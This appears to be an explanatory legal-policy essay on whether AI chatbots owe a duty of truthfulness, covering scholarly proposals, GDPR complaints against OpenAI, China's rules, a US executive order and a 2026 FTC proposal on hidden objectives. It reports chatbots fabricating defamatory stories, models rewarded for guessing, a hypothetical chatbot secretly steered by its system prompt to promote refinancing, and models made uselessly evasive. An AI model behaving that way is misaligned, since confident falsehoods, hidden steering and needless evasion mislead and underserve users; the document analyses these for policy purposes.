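Courts usually consider a chatbot's false statement because someone has complained about it, but a general duty of truthfulness would also cover falsehoods that nobody complains about. The law places no such duty on people. It punishes their false statements mainly in particular cases, such as perjury, fraud, defamation and advertising, and in 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Some scholars would still hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, and several governments have written rules about how accurate the systems must be.

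### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would judge an AI system by what it could have known, not by what it intended. Under their standard, a system is at fault if it makes a "negligent falsehood", which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this.

They think the law can demand more of AI than of people, partly because one model can repeat a falsehood to millions of users and partly because testers can examine a model far more thoroughly than they could examine a person. The standard could also rise over time, since better models should detect more of their own errors.

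If the lender's chatbot has a fee schedule that lists 35 dollars but answers 25, that is a negligent falsehood, because the correct fee was in the document. If staff forgot to update the schedule and the chatbot repeats the outdated figure, the answer is just as false, but the system could not have detected the error. The lender was careless in that case, but the standard would not cover its carelessness unless the lender had a duty of its own.

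Evans and colleagues propose that some institutions test systems before release and others judge disputed statements afterwards. Both would have to decide what is true, which is easy for the amount of a late fee, because it is in the contract, and very hard for the effects of a tax cut. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. That is a strong reason not to give one institution authority over every subject, but the danger is much smaller where an agreed record exists, as with fees, drug doses or court citations. A developer could also comply by making its model too evasive to be useful.

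### Careless speech

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, are concerned about errors too small for anyone to sue over. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they define "careless speech" as plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. If a million students get the same slightly wrong account of a historical event, none of them has a legal claim, but public knowledge becomes less accurate and more uniform.

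They next search EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the rules on liability for a duty that would cover this harm, and find only limited duties confined to particular sectors. The AI Act's accuracy requirement, for example, doesn't apply to the lender's chatbot, which isn't a high-risk system, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Wachter and her coauthors then examine fields that do have such duties, such as science, education, archives and libraries, and a German case about defamatory suggestions in Google's search box. They conclude that the law should require providers of both specialized and general-purpose models to reduce careless speech and to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

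One objection is that the cumulative harm is mostly a prediction and would be hard to measure or trace to one provider. The comparison with professions is also imperfect, because a librarian or scientist works within a field that has accepted methods, while a chatbot answers questions on any subject. A democratic process also can't settle a question of fact, because a majority may be wrong. It could more sensibly decide which sources should be given priority, or when users should be told that experts disagree.

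### Europe: accurate data about people

The GDPR already requires accuracy, but only for personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test this rule.

The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to guess this kind of fact when the training text rarely mentions it. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the man.

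The second complaint, in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the story included his real hometown and the right number of children. noyb argued that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't make the data accurate. In a 2024 joint report on ChatGPT, European data protection authorities had already said that such warnings help people interpret the output but don't satisfy the accuracy principle.

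ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb pointed out that the false information might still be inside the model. Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters don't store any, so people can demand accurate output but not a corrected model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said later that year that the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, a filter on the output may be enough. Otherwise, the question is whether retraining a model to correct one false biography is a "reasonable step".

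The principle covers few of the lender's false answers. If the chatbot tells a customer that she has missed two payments when she has missed none, it has produced inaccurate personal data, and the lender must correct the error. A wrong answer about the standard late fee isn't about any particular person, so the principle doesn't apply.

### China: from truth to "effective measures"

In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are weaker. They require providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Providers must also work to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.

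The regulator presumably recognized that no provider could meet the original requirement. The final wording also fits the Hangzhou court's distinction between inaccurate and illegal content.

The same measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to undermine the state. A true statement can therefore be illegal in China. The government demands accuracy but also decides which subjects a model may discuss accurately, which is close to what Evans and colleagues feared.

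### The US government as a customer

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

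In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on putting these principles into contracts. It relies mainly on documentation, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model's tests and limits) and acceptable use policies, and on a way for users to report bad outputs. It doesn't set a maximum error rate. The order also lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. Those instructions don't show what the model learned in training.

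The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, strongly oppose federal control over AI output but accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. They object to applying similar ideas to everyone else, particularly because the order lists concepts the administration dislikes, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The lender wouldn't have to follow the order unless it sold an AI service to a federal agency.

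### The FTC's theory of hidden objectives

In December 2025 another executive order directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". In response, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1. Its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comments, due by July 31 (FTC, 2026).

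The argument has three steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits.
2. Consumers rely on this and reasonably expect that a system isn't pursuing hidden objectives that distort its answers.
3. A company that steers outputs toward objectives that users neither chose nor would expect, without telling them, is therefore likely to deceive them. Its motive doesn't matter, so a company can't defend itself by saying that it was trying to comply with state law.

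The most discussed example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the proposal also covers companies that change outputs in response to political or public pressure. The new theory concerns what the developer designed the product to do, whereas earlier FTC cases about AI, such as the one against Workado, mostly concerned exaggerated claims about a product's abilities.

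A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage under which the company must make clear that it is prioritizing objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), adds that a one-time notice might also fail if later advertising still implied that the system aims for the most accurate answer. The disclosure has to be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what users expect.

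The theory works well for an ordinary commercial case. Suppose the lender advertises its chatbot as impartial help but uses the system prompt to make it recommend refinancing with the lender to anyone who asks about paying off a loan early. Even if every sentence the chatbot wrote were true, the lender would be misleading customers about why they were getting this advice. The FTC could probably act against the lender under its existing policy on deception, without assuming that every AI company has promised the best possible output.

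### When is a hallucination a design choice?

The proposal treats hallucinations differently because they come from technical and resource limits, not from a decision to put other objectives first. They don't "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5", the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A company can still face legal action for misstating how often its model hallucinates, so the claims that Pieces and Workado made would remain open to challenge.

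Sayyed (2026), who headed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, calls this distinction sensible in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* and wants the FTC to expand it. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), in a comment that 20 other attorneys general joined, is more cautious because developers may become able to prevent hallucinations as the technology improves, and any that remain would then result from their design choices.

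To some extent, developers already put their own objectives ahead of users', because they often grade models in a way that rewards guessing. A developer that refuses to add a safeguard such as asking the model twice, to protect its benchmark scores, has arguably done the same. It may also have a good reason, since the check would withhold some correct answers and cost more to run. The FTC would need to find out why the developer refused, and the proposal gives it little help with that.

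### Did the companies promise this?

Much of the criticism concerns the first two steps of the argument. The FTC cites marketing phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed regards these as puffery, or vague praise. In its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC itself said that ordinary consumers don't take puffery seriously. The policy also calls for outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as surveys, when a promise is only implied and isn't clear from the advertisement itself.

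The companies' promises also differ. Public Knowledge and its co-signers note that xAI advertised Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic described its model Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who chose Claude would have little reason to be surprised that it sometimes put safety first. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually have several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

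As evidence of reliance, the proposal cites a figure that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the developer's training objectives. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations cite surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI. Neither kind of evidence settles the question, because a person can distrust chatbots in general and still not check an answer about a late fee.

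Sayyed also finds the proposal selective. A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, but the proposal's examples of deception mostly involve "equity" and left-wing ideology. A user whose request triggers an undisclosed safety rule also doesn't get what she asked for. Sayyed would apply the same test to every hidden objective, treating it as deceptive only if there was evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them.

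Some supporters want the theory to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, asks the FTC to require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. It also suggests that developers keep records of their major data sources to support their accuracy claims. These records would resemble the evidence that Workado must now keep, and they would be useful whatever one thinks of the rest of the proposal.

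### Accurate at predicting what?

The FTC worries that companies will make their models less accurate to avoid discriminatory results. The attorneys general say correcting for bias makes products more accurate. Either view can be right about a hiring model, depending on what the model is supposed to predict.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 past applicants, half of them under 40 and half older. In each group, 200 people would have done the job well. The managers hired all 200 of the capable younger applicants but only 100 of the capable older ones, and nobody else. A vendor trains a model to copy the managers' decisions perfectly, then builds a corrected version that selects all 400 capable applicants.

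| | Agrees with the managers' past decisions | Correctly identifies who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the managers | 100% | 90% |
| Corrected model | 90% | 100% |

The correction reduced accuracy by 10 points if "accurate" means matching the past decisions, but raised it by 10 points if it means finding people who can do the job. The uncorrected model would mislead an employer that bought a tool advertised as finding the best candidates, even though the vendor could truthfully report a perfect test result.

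The vendor could probably measure only the first kind of accuracy, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have performed. The past decisions are easy to obtain, so a vendor may well use them for both training and testing without noticing that they are the wrong target.

The FTC's worry is justified in other cases. Suppose that 200 of the younger applicants and 150 of the older ones would do the job well, and that a model selects exactly those 350. If the vendor then forces the model to select 175 from each group, it rejects 25 capable younger applicants and accepts 25 older ones who would do badly. Accuracy falls from 100 to 95 percent by the standard the employer cares about. The vendor should tell the employer about the drop, whatever its reasons for the change.

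So whether correcting bias makes a model less accurate depends on where the bias came from and how the vendor corrected it. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC, an organization of consumer lawyers, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee, which wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants, and finds it bizarre that fixing such a system could count as deception. Under the FTC's own theory, the fix should count as deception only if it defeated an objective that the landlord reasonably expected, and a landlord who wants reliable tenants gains from approving more of them.

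Discrimination law applies whichever target the vendor chose. The attorneys general mention a company that paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older job applicants, and a student loan company that settled with Massachusetts over its AI screening. They argue that customers expect a product to comply with the law. That is plausible for employers, who are themselves liable for discrimination.

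### Free speech

Public Knowledge and its co-signers compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must either change their editorial practices or carry a prominent notice about their ideology. They argue that developers make similar editorial choices when they select training data and decide which answers to reward. In their view, developers have no unaltered, neutral model to return to, because a model that has completed only its first training stage isn't much use until people teach it how to answer.

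They also argue that the disclosure option makes matters worse. The government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their products, but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A future FTC could also use the same power against models whose answers about climate or vaccines it disliked.

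TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, likewise complains that the draft doesn't explain how the First Amendment allows the FTC to use its authority in this way. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution doesn't protect, rather than editorial judgment. Courts haven't settled how far training a model counts as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as expression but didn't decide the question for AI.

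The objection is strongest where the FTC would have to judge the answer itself, such as an essay on a disputed historical event, and weak where a company made a specific promise that anyone can check. If the lender advertises that its chatbot uses only the official fee schedule, but the chatbot searches the web, the FTC can prove the claim false without judging anyone's opinions. Sayyed would limit the theory to promises of this kind, such as a promise that a system will consult specified sources or avoid specified data.

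Public Knowledge and its co-signers propose disclosures that might survive a constitutional challenge, including model cards and system prompts. A system prompt already exists as text, so publishing it doesn't force a company to characterize its own values. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some degree of transparency about system prompts. Publishing the lender's system prompt would have shown its customers the instruction to recommend refinancing.

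### Can the FTC override Colorado?

The proposal relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a federal rule overrides a conflicting state law even though Congress never said so. The main example is Colorado's revised AI Act. The FTC is concerned that the Act could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, and that companies might quietly distort their models to avoid that liability.

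The best argument against preemption is that the FTC itself allows disclosure, so a company can satisfy both governments by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado law and telling users that it has done so. Sayyed makes this point and adds that a nonbinding policy statement can't override state law. The attorneys general also say the FTC lacks this power, since preemption is a matter for Congress and the courts. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC could reply that Colorado's law pressures developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. Courts sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs a federal one, even when a company can comply with both.

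Even then, most of Colorado's requirements for the lender would be unaffected, because notice, correction and human review don't alter the model's output. Some commenters share the FTC's concern about other state laws but don't want it to have more power. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credit the proposal with drawing attention to the free-speech problems of state AI laws, but worry about federal regulators deciding what makes a model accurate.

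### The proposal and the subpoenas

The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version of the statement as of early December 2026. Even a final version would only describe how the agency intends to apply existing law, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case.

The agency has begun investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose marketing it quoted. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

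Nothing in these reports suggests that the investigation concerns ideological steering or the accuracy of answers. But it rests on the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so the FTC could compare the companies' public statements about safety with their internal documents, and it wouldn't need the new theory to bring such a case.

### What falls on the provider and what on the deployer

These rules divide the work between the two companies in different ways.

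| Rule | Provider of the model | Lender that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | Correct or block false statements about people in its own service | Do the same for what its chatbot tells or records about customers |
| China's interim measures | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and training data | The same, since a firm that offers a chatbot to the public counts as a provider |
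| US procurement rules | Document the model and accept the two principles in the contract | Nothing, unless it sells AI services to an agency |
| FTC proposal | Disclose unexpected objectives built in during training | Disclose unexpected objectives that it adds through instructions or further training |

The proposals by Evans and colleagues and by Wachter and her coauthors would put most of the burden on providers, who alone can change how a model learns to answer. The FTC's theory could reach deployers too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) warns financial firms that they could be liable if they don't disclose how building state-law compliance into a model may reduce its accuracy. Arnold & Porter adds that a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model might be at risk even though it can't control many of the model's features. The FTC has no authority over banks,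 but bank supervisors enforce the same ban on deceptive practices.

The lender can't disclose a training objective it doesn't know about, so before signing the contract it can ask its provider whether the model has objectives that might affect answers about loans, and require notice if they change. It should also avoid repeating the provider's slogans as its own. If the lender described the chatbot as "truth-seeking" on its website, it would be making that claim itself and would need evidence for it.

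Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's analysis, suggests that companies compare their public statements about accuracy with what their systems are designed to optimize. For the rented chatbot, the lender can start with the system prompt, which its own staff wrote. If the prompt includes an instruction to recommend refinancing, the lender can delete it or put a notice beside the answer that the chatbot promotes the lender's own loans.
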